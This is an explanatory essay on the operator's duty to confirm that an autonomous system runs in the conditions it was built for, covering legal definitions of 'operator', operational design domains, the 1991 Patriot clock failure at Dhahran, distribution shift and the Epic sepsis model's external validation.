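# The operator's duty to confirm that an autonomous system is in the environment it was built for

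## The duty in question and the terms it depends on

An autonomous system is a machine or program that receives a goal from people and selects its own steps towards it. Examples include drones that inspect power lines, self-driving cars and weapons that pick their own targets. Developers design, train and test each system for certain conditions, and it can fail in others. An environment check means confirming that the conditions of use match the ones the developers prepared for. Different laws give this job to different people, and it is an open question how much of it should fall to the operator, the person who starts, directs or supervises the system in use.

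Whether a system counts as autonomous depends partly on its surroundings. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the view of a working group of robotics engineers, reports some consensus on three marks of autonomy: independent decisions in pursuit of goals, limited human intervention, and complex, unpredictable environments. The working group classes a robot on an assembly line as automation, however clever it is, because the plant controls everything the robot can meet and engineers can predict all of its behaviour. Whoever laid out the production line has in effect checked the environment in advance, but nobody has done this for a system that works outdoors.

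In an invented case, a grid company buys a drone that flies along power lines and photographs them. The manufacturer trained the drone's vision software on footage from clear days between May and September. One January morning, an employee of the grid company launches the drone over snow. The cold drains the battery early, and the drone lands on the snow-covered glass roof of a greenhouse, because flat, pale, even patches in the summer footage had nearly always been concrete.

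Recognizing the mismatch required knowing both that the footage contained no snow and that there was snow where the drone was being used. The manufacturer knew what the footage contained, but not where the drone would be in January. The employee could see the snow, but perhaps nobody had told her that the footage contained none.

Who could have prevented the flight is a separate question. The employee could have left the drone in its case, her employer could have grounded the fleet for the winter, the manufacturer could have built in a lock that blocks take-off over snow, and the aviation authority could have refused permission for winter flights. Liability for the greenhouse is another question, and a court might hold the grid company liable simply because the drone was the company's, with little regard for what anyone there knew. These questions are easy to confuse. The employee was the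 last person able to stop the flight, but it does not follow that she could have known to stop it, or that she should pay for the damage.

### The parties, and the word "operator"

The manufacturer in this story is the developer, which designs, trains and tests the system. EU law uses the term "provider" for the organisation that puts its name on the product. The grid company is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The employee is the operator. The aviation authority is a regulator, a public body that sets conditions for use and can grant or refuse permission. One person can fill more than one role, as a hobbyist with a home-built drone does.

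Legal texts do not keep to this vocabulary, and "operator" is the word they treat least consistently. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses it as an umbrella term. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines an operator as a "provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor". *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that a single term lets the legislators write common provisions for all these parties, while each party's particular duties depend on its role and its control over the system. So the manufacturer and the grid company would both be operators, and the employee, who flies under her employer's authority, probably would not. A rule in the Act addressed to "operators" therefore does not establish who must check the weather.

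American weapons policy uses "operator" to mean an individual. The glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The 2012 version of the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that acts without further intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, but the glossary's "person" seems to restore that meaning. This wording may change. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the president ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the order allowed 90 days. That period ended in early September. The definitions quoted here are those of January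 2023.

In European drone law the operator is usually a company. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines the operator as "any legal or natural person operating or intending to operate" a drone, and calls the individual who flies it the remote pilot. *Who is a drone operator* (2020), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that when a pilot works for a firm that sells drone services, the firm is the operator, while someone who buys a drone for leisure flying is both operator and remote pilot. The grid company's employee is therefore an operator in the ordinary sense but not under the EU regulation.

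In US usage, a remote pilot might also count as an operator. The Federal Aviation Administration's glossary, as quoted in Angle of Attack's *Operator (UAS)*, applies the term to "the owner and/or remote pilot" of an unmanned aircraft. But American usage may be moving towards the European one. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a proposed US rule for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight that would shift the burden of compliance from individual pilots to the operating organisation. Pilots would no longer need a traditional airman certificate, and the organisation would have to train its own staff and employ supervisors.

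The meaning of "autonomous" also varies. In the EU drone regulation, a flight is autonomous only if the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The US directive uses a broader definition, under which a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input is autonomous even if an operator can override it. If the grid company's employee had an abort button, her flight was not autonomous in the European sense, even though the drone chose its own landing place. The classification can also depend on how a system is used. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the arms company Anduril that can recognise and track targets by itself. An operator still makes the final decision to strike, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, so the military reportedly uses the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon although it could operate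 autonomously.

### How the behaviour depends on the conditions

The drone learned to treat pale, even surfaces as safe through training, without anyone writing that rule. The manufacturer's engineers collected images, had people label each one as a good or bad landing place, and fed the images to a program that used millions of adjustable numbers to compute a score for each image. A training procedure compared each score with the label and shifted the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the average error over the whole collection was small, and the engineers stopped adjusting the numbers and shipped the product.

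The procedure reduces only that average. An image outside the collection does not affect it, so the score for a snowfield depends on whatever regularities happened to work for the summer images. If "pale and even" was enough to tell concrete from crops, the numbers may encode nothing finer. The program will still score the snowfield, because the same arithmetic runs on any image, and the score may well be high. Engineers call the range and relative frequency of situations in the collection the training distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the situations the system encounters in use.

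Handwritten software also depends on assumptions about its surroundings. Suppose a programmer at the manufacturer wrote a rule that cuts the motors when the downward laser reads ten centimetres. The rule assumes that whatever reflects the laser will also bear the drone's weight, which is true of concrete but not of powder snow. A careful reviewer might spot this by reading the line of code, whereas the learned part of the software has no such line to read. But programmers rarely write down all their assumptions, and Leahy and colleagues say that engineers need new techniques to verify software that detects departures from those assumptions.

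### Three environments that are easy to confuse

The environment a system "was built for" can mean the one in its training data, the one its designers intended, or the one in which engineers tested it, and these may differ.

Suppose the manufacturer promises in the manual that the drone can inspect rural power lines all year. The car industry calls a written statement of such conditions the operational design domain. The training footage is all from summer, but it includes some suburbs because the manufacturer bought part of it from a mapping firm. Engineers tested the finished drone in October, in wind and fog, and it did well. The January flight was outside the training and tested environments but inside the intended one, so the grid company could truthfully tell the greenhouse owner that it had used the drone as described in the manual. A flight in fog is inside the intended and tested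 environments, although the training data contained no fog. A July flight over a suburb is covered by the training data, but the designers never meant the drone to fly there and nobody has tested it there.

Tested conditions tend to be narrower than intended ones. One practical reason is that real-world testing can take too long. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a vehicle have fewer than one accident per million hours when it drives in daylight on major highways. Showing this by driving alone, with 95% confidence and a constant accident rate, would take about three million hours without an accident, or some 340 years for one vehicle. The working group also says that gathering enough real-world data would mean using unverified systems for a long time. Engineers instead derive requirements for the sensors, the actuators and the control system and check those, or they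 run the system in a simulation. The simulated environment is itself a model, so it lacks any feature of the real world that the designers did not know about.

The US directive has separate rules for a weapon's intended environment and for its testing. Senior officials must review an approved weapon again if its intended operating environment changes so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Commanders must use weapons consistently with their design and testing. The directive seems to have no comparable rule for the data from which a weapon's software learned. The nearest provision requires a monitoring regime that covers "changes in operational environment, data inputs, and use".

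### Checking before use and monitoring during it

A check before use ends in a decision whether to launch. Monitoring during use continues as long as the system runs, and it is of little use unless a person or mechanism can act on what it shows. The EU drone regulation separates the two for flights that need an authorisation or a formal declaration. Before the flight, the remote pilot must make sure that the surroundings fit the "limitations and conditions" that the authority has authorised or the company has declared. During the flight, the pilot must keep within those limits and end the flight if continuing may endanger people, animals, property, other aircraft or the environment.

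The pilot compares the surroundings with a list of authorised or declared limits, not with the training data. If the list does not mention snow, the grid company's employee can carry out this check conscientiously and still launch a drone whose software has no basis for telling a roof from a landing pad.

Even a perfect check before launch would not help if a snowstorm arrived afterwards. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report from a series of American workshops, describes assurance, the reasoned case that a system is safe enough, as "context-dependent and not once and for all". Such a case is useful only in the context it was made for, and an autonomous system's surroundings can change abruptly. Monitoring also has limits. Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects when a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as they should, but cannot determine whether the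 vehicle should brake earlier from then on, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions. A person could make that decision, but Topcu and colleagues warn that coordination between a system and its operator can introduce new failures.

When a flight is autonomous in the EU sense, no remote pilot can intervene, so the check before launch matters more. The regulation still requires the company to allocate the pilot's tasks, including the check of the surroundings, under its own procedures and for every phase of the flight.

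### Moral and legal duties

Topcu and colleagues write that a software flaw in an autonomous system is no longer just a bug but "a potential violation of law and morality". An act can violate one without violating the other. An employee who sees the snow, suspects that the drone will not cope and launches it anyway acts wrongly even if no statute forbids it. If she had no way of learning about the summer footage, it is hard to blame her for failing to compare the field with it (though one might blame her for not asking). Moral blame seems to require that the person could have done better, but legal liability does not have to. Legislators can make the grid company pay for the greenhouse even if nobody there could have known about the footage, perhaps because they want companies to find out. Some duties are internal rules, such as the US directive, which binds the Defense Department's own people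 as a matter of policy.

The question is whether the operator has a moral or legal duty to confirm that a system is in the environment it was built for, and how far that duty can extend when other people hold some of the facts. One view is that the operator should check because she is the only person there. Another is that only the developer knows what to check for, so a duty on the operator mostly excuses the people who could have told her. On either view, an operator who finds the system in snow, for example, can tell whether it was built for snow only if somebody wrote down the intended conditions.

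## How the conditions a system was built for are written down

An operator can check a system's surroundings against its limits only if those limits are stated, and some laws require suppliers to include them in the instructions for use. The usual way of writing them down comes from the car industry, and engineers have since adopted it for aircraft, railways and banking software.

### The operational design domain

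SAE International (2021), an association of engineers, gives the standard definition of the operational design domain (ODD) in J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels. The ODD is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". It includes restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a driverless vehicle that may drive only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The ODD depends on what the designers intended, so it stays the same even if the vehicle drives badly in those conditions or drives well in other conditions.

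ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard known as ISO 34503, groups the conditions under three top-level classes. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. Each class divides into finer attributes, and the developer chooses how much detail to specify. A developer who permits a broad attribute also permits everything the standard lists beneath it. If a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, the developer has to specify that limit, because "rain" alone would include heavy rain.

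Turning a phrase like "good visibility" into a number takes several steps. Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri work through them for an automated lane-keeping system in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*. A UN regulation permits such systems to drive at up to 130 km/h, and at that speed they must detect what is ahead from at least 150 metres away. In a driving simulator, a single camera reached 204.8 metres by day but only 135 metres at night, so the developer must add a sensor or exclude night driving. Adding a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, raised the night figure to 193.4 metres. For the car with only a camera, the paper proposes the rule "The system shall not operate at nighttime up to speed of 130 km/h". Read literally, this bans night driving at every speed, although the regulation sets a separate minimum distance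 for each speed and the camera might have met the minimum for a slower car.

Limits can also specify how long a condition may last. SAE describes a system that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines are faded for a short stretch, the system continues briefly by using a digital map and following the car in front, and SAE does not necessarily count this as leaving the ODD. If the lines disappear for longer, the system prompts the person on standby to take over. ISO similarly lets a manufacturer set a boundary such as "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall".

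### A sample ODD for a shuttle bus

The following ODD is for a hypothetical driverless shuttle that runs between a town's railway station and its hospital. A dispatcher sends it out each morning.

| Class | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Route | The mapped 6 km between station and hospital |
| Scenery | Roads | Paved, speed limit up to 50 km/h, gradient up to 8%, no roundabouts |
| Environment | Rain | Below 2.5 mm per hour |
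| Environment | Snow and ice | None on the road |
| Environment | Air temperature | 3 °C to 38 °C |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 150 m |
| Environment | Light | Sunrise to sunset |
| Environment | Mobile network | No gap longer than 5 seconds |
| Dynamic | Other road users | Motor vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians; no horse riders |
| Dynamic | Shuttle's own speed | Up to 40 km/h without rainfall, up to 25 km/h in rain |

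The dispatcher can check much of this before the first trip by looking up the time of sunrise and reading a thermometer and a rain gauge. This is why ISO wants the ODD to be understandable to the driver or dispatcher. But she cannot confirm at 7:00 a.m. that no horse rider will turn into the road at 10:30. The entry on horse riders is useful only if the shuttle can detect the horse and stop. ISO uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions a vehicle may meet where it will work, and notes that in practice no ODD covers all of them.

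### What the list leaves out

The table sets a range for each condition but has almost no rules for combinations. Suppose it is 4 °C, 20 minutes after sunrise, and a shower has just ended. The low sun glares off the wet asphalt, and a cyclist in dark clothing rides out of the glare. These conditions satisfy every entry in the table. The speed rule allows 40 km/h because it depends on whether rain is falling, not on whether the road is wet.

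The developer could add a rule for wet roads in low sun, since ISO's format allows conditional entries. But dividing ten conditions into three bands each gives 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, and testing each for ten minutes would take more than a year of nonstop driving. Developers also can't always tell in advance which combinations matter. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) says that the ranges of some parameters are quite evident, but that the connections between parameters can be "almost impossible to define beforehand", for example when they depend on the weather.

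A list of permitted conditions also omits how often each one occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why this matters with a program that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers used only permitted inputs and calculated correctly, but neither measured the accuracy a German customer should expect.

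Developers may have almost no examples of very rare events. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic sign that appears in only a handful of training images. The sign is legal and stands on a permitted road, but the vehicle's software may never have learned to recognize it.

Other gaps come from features of the training data that nobody thought to record. Suppose the shuttle's developer collected its footage from cars with cameras 1.4 metres above the road, but the shuttle's camera is at 2.6 metres, so pedestrians appear from a steeper angle. The table has no entry for camera height because nobody regarded it as an operating condition. ASAM, an industry body that writes standards for vehicle development, accepts in a concept paper that an ODD can be complete only relative to a chosen list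 of attributes. Its proposed format requires the developer to place every attribute on that list inside or outside the boundary, but the list can never be exhaustive.

### Inside the ODD but outside the training distribution

Hodge and colleagues draw the ODD as a region of the real world and what the model has learned as a smaller, imperfect region within it. Some of the ODD lies outside the learned region because the developer had too little data. The learned region also has holes where the data existed but training failed to make use of it. Because of these gaps, a system can be within its ODD and still receive inputs unlike anything it learned from, as the drone did over snow.

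Better drafting would close only some of this gap. As *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out, engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain, so they supply examples instead. An exact list of the conditions, requested afterwards, would be the specification they could not write in the first place. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore treats whether an input is in the ODD as a separate question from whether it is in the distribution considered during training.

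Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, offer a rough measure of the gap. Their method builds an ODD backwards, from data. Each recorded state of the system, such as a combination of altitudes and speeds, becomes an anchor point. A new state x gets a score from each anchor, equal to 1 at the anchor itself and falling towards 0 with distance. The method combines the scores as

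α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two anchors each give 0.6 and the rest give nothing, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. States that score above a threshold count as inside.

The researchers tested this method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose ODD they already knew, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. They set the threshold so that it should wrongly exclude about 10% of states like those recorded. Of the test points inside the known ODD, the method accepted only 59% in the vertical case and 46% in the horizontal one. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the records, which leave large parts of the known ODD empty despite numbering in the hundreds of thousands. The percentages depend on how they chose the test points, so they are not a general estimate.

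### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

Hand-written software can also have an unstated limit. The best-documented case is probably the Patriot, an American air-defence system, in the 1991 Gulf War. The US General Accounting Office investigated the case for Congress and published its findings in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

The Patriot's designers built it for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected batteries to avoid detection by moving often and running for only a few hours at any one site. In the Gulf, the Army placed most batteries in permanent positions to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound.

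Once the radar had found a likely Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then processed signals only from the range gate, a limited area around that point. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer ignored the missile.

The error came from the clock, which counted tenths of a second from the moment the system was switched on. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so every conversion lost a little. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick. After 100 hours:

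100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO puts the resulting shift of the range gate at 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres. Both figures are more than four times the 137 metres that GAO lists for 20 hours, when the system could no longer track its target.

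On 11 February, the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials thought this was atypical because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for so long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not use the data to calculate how long a Patriot could safely run. The calculation is simple. The shift grows in proportion to time and tracking fails at 50%, so the limit was about 20 hours.

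On 21 February, the office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was coming. It did not specify how many hours that meant. Officials later said they had assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

On 25 February, the battery protecting Dhahran Air Base in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours. It failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The attack also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

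The crew could have tracked the system's running time with a wristwatch and a notepad, and they could have set its clock back to zero by switching it off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds. But nobody had told them how many hours of running time were too many. A cautious crew might have asked what "very long" meant, or restarted every few hours to be safe. Each restart, though, would have left an air base undefended for a minute or more, and the warning did not say whether restarting that often was necessary. The Project Office had the data to calculate the limit and could have sent it with the warning. It seems wrong to say that the crew failed to make a check when they had not been given the figure to check against.

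A modern template might not have prompted anyone to write the figure down either. ISO's three classes mostly describe a vehicle's surroundings. ISO covers the vehicle's internal condition, which would probably include hours since the last restart, in an annex that is only informative.

### Recent attempts to state the limits

Much of the work since 2025 has gone into making ODDs easier to write and exchange. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) argues that existing taxonomies typically rely on ordinary language, which software cannot readily compare with a test or a sensor reading. ASAM (2025) released OpenODD, a free machine-readable format, and BSI (2025), the British standards body, published a practical guide to writing an ODD under the ISO standard. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Volkswagen is applying OpenODD to its self-driving vans,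 and that the manager in charge says the industry is unclear about the basic terms.

For learned systems, some engineers now write limits in terms of the input itself. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a railway application that examines images of a part. Experts limited the brightness of the image, the rotation of the part (30 degrees either way) and its displacement (5 millimetres). A worker could check the rotation with a protractor and the displacement with a ruler. Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the ODD, so that a developer can test whether each condition appears in the training data about as often as in the real world. This test would have shown that the drone's footage was all from summer, provided that somebody had listed snow as a condition and knew how often it fell.

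The data-derived ODD of Christensen and colleagues follows the records most closely, but no person could use it unaided, because a computer would have to compare the sky with its 622,110 anchor points during use. The method also keeps any faults in its data, so unsafe conditions that appear in the records stay inside the boundary. The researchers present the result as one piece of evidence within a larger safety argument. There seems to be a trade-off between entries that a person can check, such as rain or daylight, which are only loosely related to what the software learned, and entries that describe the learned data well, which mainly machines can read.

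Software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by using other software, don't operate on roads or in weather. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore redefines the ODD for them as the use case, the data, the operational scope, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. A bank would record this in a profile alongside the agent's degree of autonomy, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. In the paper's example, an agent that sorts out problem payments may read records and draft messages, but may not move money or contact anyone outside the bank. The profile also has an expiry date, which the Dhahran crew had no equivalent of, and a list of changes that cancel the profile. When the supplier ships a new version of the underlying model, the bank suspends the profile until it has tested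 the agent again.

The proposal is still a working draft. Hsu and colleagues say no published standard yet specifies how to state an agent's limits in testable form. At the lowest of their three levels of assurance, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running any tests. They also expect that institutions with a mix of old systems may struggle to list every tool an agent can reach.

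Most agents on the market come with much less documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for eight items of safety information on each of 30 widely used agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Only four of the agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than of the underlying model. Some developers may give customers more information privately. If they don't, a company that wants to know whether its use of an agent matches the tested conditions will have to ask the developer.

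## How performance falls when conditions differ from training

A mismatch between tested and actual conditions can be harmless. The shuttle bus would drive just as well if the hospital repainted its gates, but it might fail to stop for a horse. How far performance falls depends largely on what has changed and on which features of the training data the system relies on.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

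Engineers write x for an input, such as a photograph, and y for the correct answer, such as "safe to land". P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is correct, and P(y|x) is the probability that an answer is correct for a given input.

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. This happens when a child starts using dictation software trained on adult speech. The child makes sounds that were rare in the training data, but a given sound still stands for the same word. The drone's January flight was probably a covariate shift too, since a snow-covered glass roof would have been a bad landing place at any time. Such a shift would not harm a program that had learned the right answer for every possible input, but no training set covers them all.

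In a label shift, P(y), the frequency of each kind of case, changes while each kind looks the same as before. Flu causes much the same cough and fever in January as in July, but far more people have it in January, so a doctor should suspect it more readily then.

In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes because the same input now calls for a different answer. A nod means "yes" in most of Europe and traditionally "no" in Bulgaria. A visitor to Sofia can see the nod perfectly well and still misunderstand it. (A label shift also alters P(y|x), but in a way that simple arithmetic can correct.)

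Some of these shifts are much easier for an operator to notice than others. The grid company's employee could see the snow, but she could not see a label shift in any single photograph, because it shows only in counts across many cases. A concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, so an environment check that only compared them with the training data would miss it. Real changes often mix all three kinds of shift.

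### How a detector's alarms become less reliable

Suppose the grid company's drone also carries a detector for cracked insulators. It has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it raises an alarm for 90% of cracked insulators, and a specificity of 95%, which means that it stays silent for 95% of sound ones. The manufacturer tested it on an old line where 20% of the insulators were cracked. The grid company uses it on a newer line where 1% are. For 10,000 insulators on each line, the expected results are:

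| | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked insulators | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 1,800 | 90 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 15% |

The detector treats any given insulator the same way on both lines. But the new line has 9,900 sound insulators, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, or 495, far more than the 90 cracks it finds.

Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it rises slightly, from 94% to 95%. The absence of an alarm also becomes a more reliable sign that an insulator is not cracked. Among insulators without an alarm, 2.6% were cracked on the old line (200 of 7,800), compared with about 0.1% on the new line (10 of 9,415).

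A maintenance manager could correct for the shift with a short calculation. On the old line, the odds that an alarm was correct were 1,800 to 400, or 4.5 to 1. The odds that a randomly chosen insulator was cracked were 1 to 4 on the old line and are 1 to 99 on the new line, which is 24.75 times lower. Dividing 4.5 by 24.75 gives odds of about 0.18 to 1, or a 15% chance that an alarm on the new line is correct. For this calculation, the manager needs the detector's test results from the manufacturer and the rate of cracks on the new line. The company can estimate that rate by having people inspect a random sample of insulators, including some for which the detector raised no alarm.

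### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. The drone's bias toward pale, even surfaces was one. When several cues accompany the correct answer in the training data, the program may come to depend on the one that is easiest to extract, even if it has nothing to do with why the answer is correct. Developers usually test the program on data set aside from the same source, which contains the same coincidence, so the program passes.

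Zech and colleagues (2018) studied this with chest X-rays in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. They trained a neural network on images from two American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore score well by detecting the institution instead of signs of pneumonia, and the researchers showed that a network could identify the institution in more than 99.9% of cases.

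AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A rule that used only the institution where the X-ray was taken reached 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two institutions it was trained on, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University, where knowing the source was no help. The drop doesn't establish how much of the 0.931 came from recognizing the institution, since the patients in Indiana differed in other ways too. But a hospital that had read only the 0.931 figure would have expected too much of the network.

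### A theoretical limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved an upper limit on the error that a program can make in new conditions. For a program that sorts inputs into two classes, the limit is

ε_T ≤ ε_S + ½d + λ.

On the left, ε_T is the share of mistakes in the new conditions (the target domain). The term ε_S is the share of mistakes in the original conditions (the source domain).

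The term d measures how different the two domains are for the kind of program in question. Any two programs that the training procedure could have produced disagree on some share of inputs in the source domain and some share in the target domain. The largest gap between those shares, across all such pairs, is ½d. Two versions of the drone's software might agree on every summer image and disagree on half the winter ones, which would make ½d at least 0.5. The developer could not have told from the summer images which version was better.

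The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single program could achieve in the two domains. It is small if one rule works well in both and large after a severe concept shift, such as a move from Berlin, where a nod means yes, to Sofia, where it can mean no.

To prove the limit, let h be the program in use and h* the best program for both domains. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often there than in the source domain, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and ½d gives the limit.

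If the drone's software has a 3% error rate in summer, ½d is 0.30 and λ is 0.02, its error rate in winter is at most 35%. The actual rate could be much lower, such as 4%, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

The employee in the field could not calculate even this ceiling. The manufacturer can tell her ε_S. To estimate d, someone needs the training images and a large set of winter images, and there may be no winter images before the first winter flight. Engineers who have both sets usually train a second program to tell them apart and treat its success as a sign that d is large. To estimate λ, someone also has to know the correct answers for the winter images, such as which snow-covered surfaces would have borne the drone's weight. The calculation would often be useless for large neural networks anyway, because they are so flexible that some pair of them probably agrees on nearly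 all the training images and disagrees on nearly all the winter ones. That makes d so large that the ceiling approaches 100%. The formula also limits only the average error, and she has to decide about a single flight.

### Benchmarks for shifted images

Because theory gives such loose limits, researchers mostly measure the drop directly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of damaged copies of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, which cover 1,000 categories. The photographs were damaged in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five strengths each. ResNet-50, then a standard network, classified about 76% of the clean photographs correctly and, on average, about 39% of the damaged ones. This was a covariate shift, because the damage changed the photographs but not the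 correct answers.

Artificial fog differs from real fog, so *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) brings together ten datasets with natural shifts. In one, the task is to detect tumours in small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. A network trained on images from three of the hospitals was correct on 93.2% of new images from those three and 70.3% of images from another hospital. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and the network had apparently learned some of those differences along with the tumours.

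Newer models have closed much of both gaps. On ImageNet-C's error scale, a network from 2012 scores 100 and ResNet-50 scores 77. Siméoni and colleagues (2025) report a score of about 20 for *DINOv3*, a vision model from Meta trained on 1.7 billion images. On the WILDS tumour images, Kumar and colleagues reached 96.5% accuracy at the unfamiliar hospital in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) by starting from a large model trained on images from the web. The 2019 and 2021 figures therefore don't reliably show how a current system would perform in fog or at a new hospital, but they do show how far performance can fall when the clean test results look fine.

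### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Benchmarks cannot show how a finished system will perform when a hospital buys it and uses it on its own patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

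*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. With an alarm at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), although it raised alarms for 18% of all patients. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

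The change of hospital may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also changed what counted as a correct answer. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

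The model's inputs may also have inflated its scores. It used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Relying on these orders looks much like a shortcut, because a model can score well this way without giving the doctor any new information.

The choice of sepsis definition alone can substantially change a model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of Epic's model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three established definitions. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition.

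Comparisons between hospitals within one study give better evidence that the setting matters. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the original model at nine hospitals in one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest values came from the two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of patients. AUROC doesn't depend on how common a disease is, so a pure label shift could not have caused this. Perhaps those hospitals had sicker patients, whose sepsis is harder to tell from their other illnesses.

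Conditions can differ even between wards. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a study of a single hospital, reports that 95.1% of the clinical variables examined had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that difference may reflect the number of patients in each ward. The study's machine learning models maintained their performance better across wards than scores with fixed rules did.

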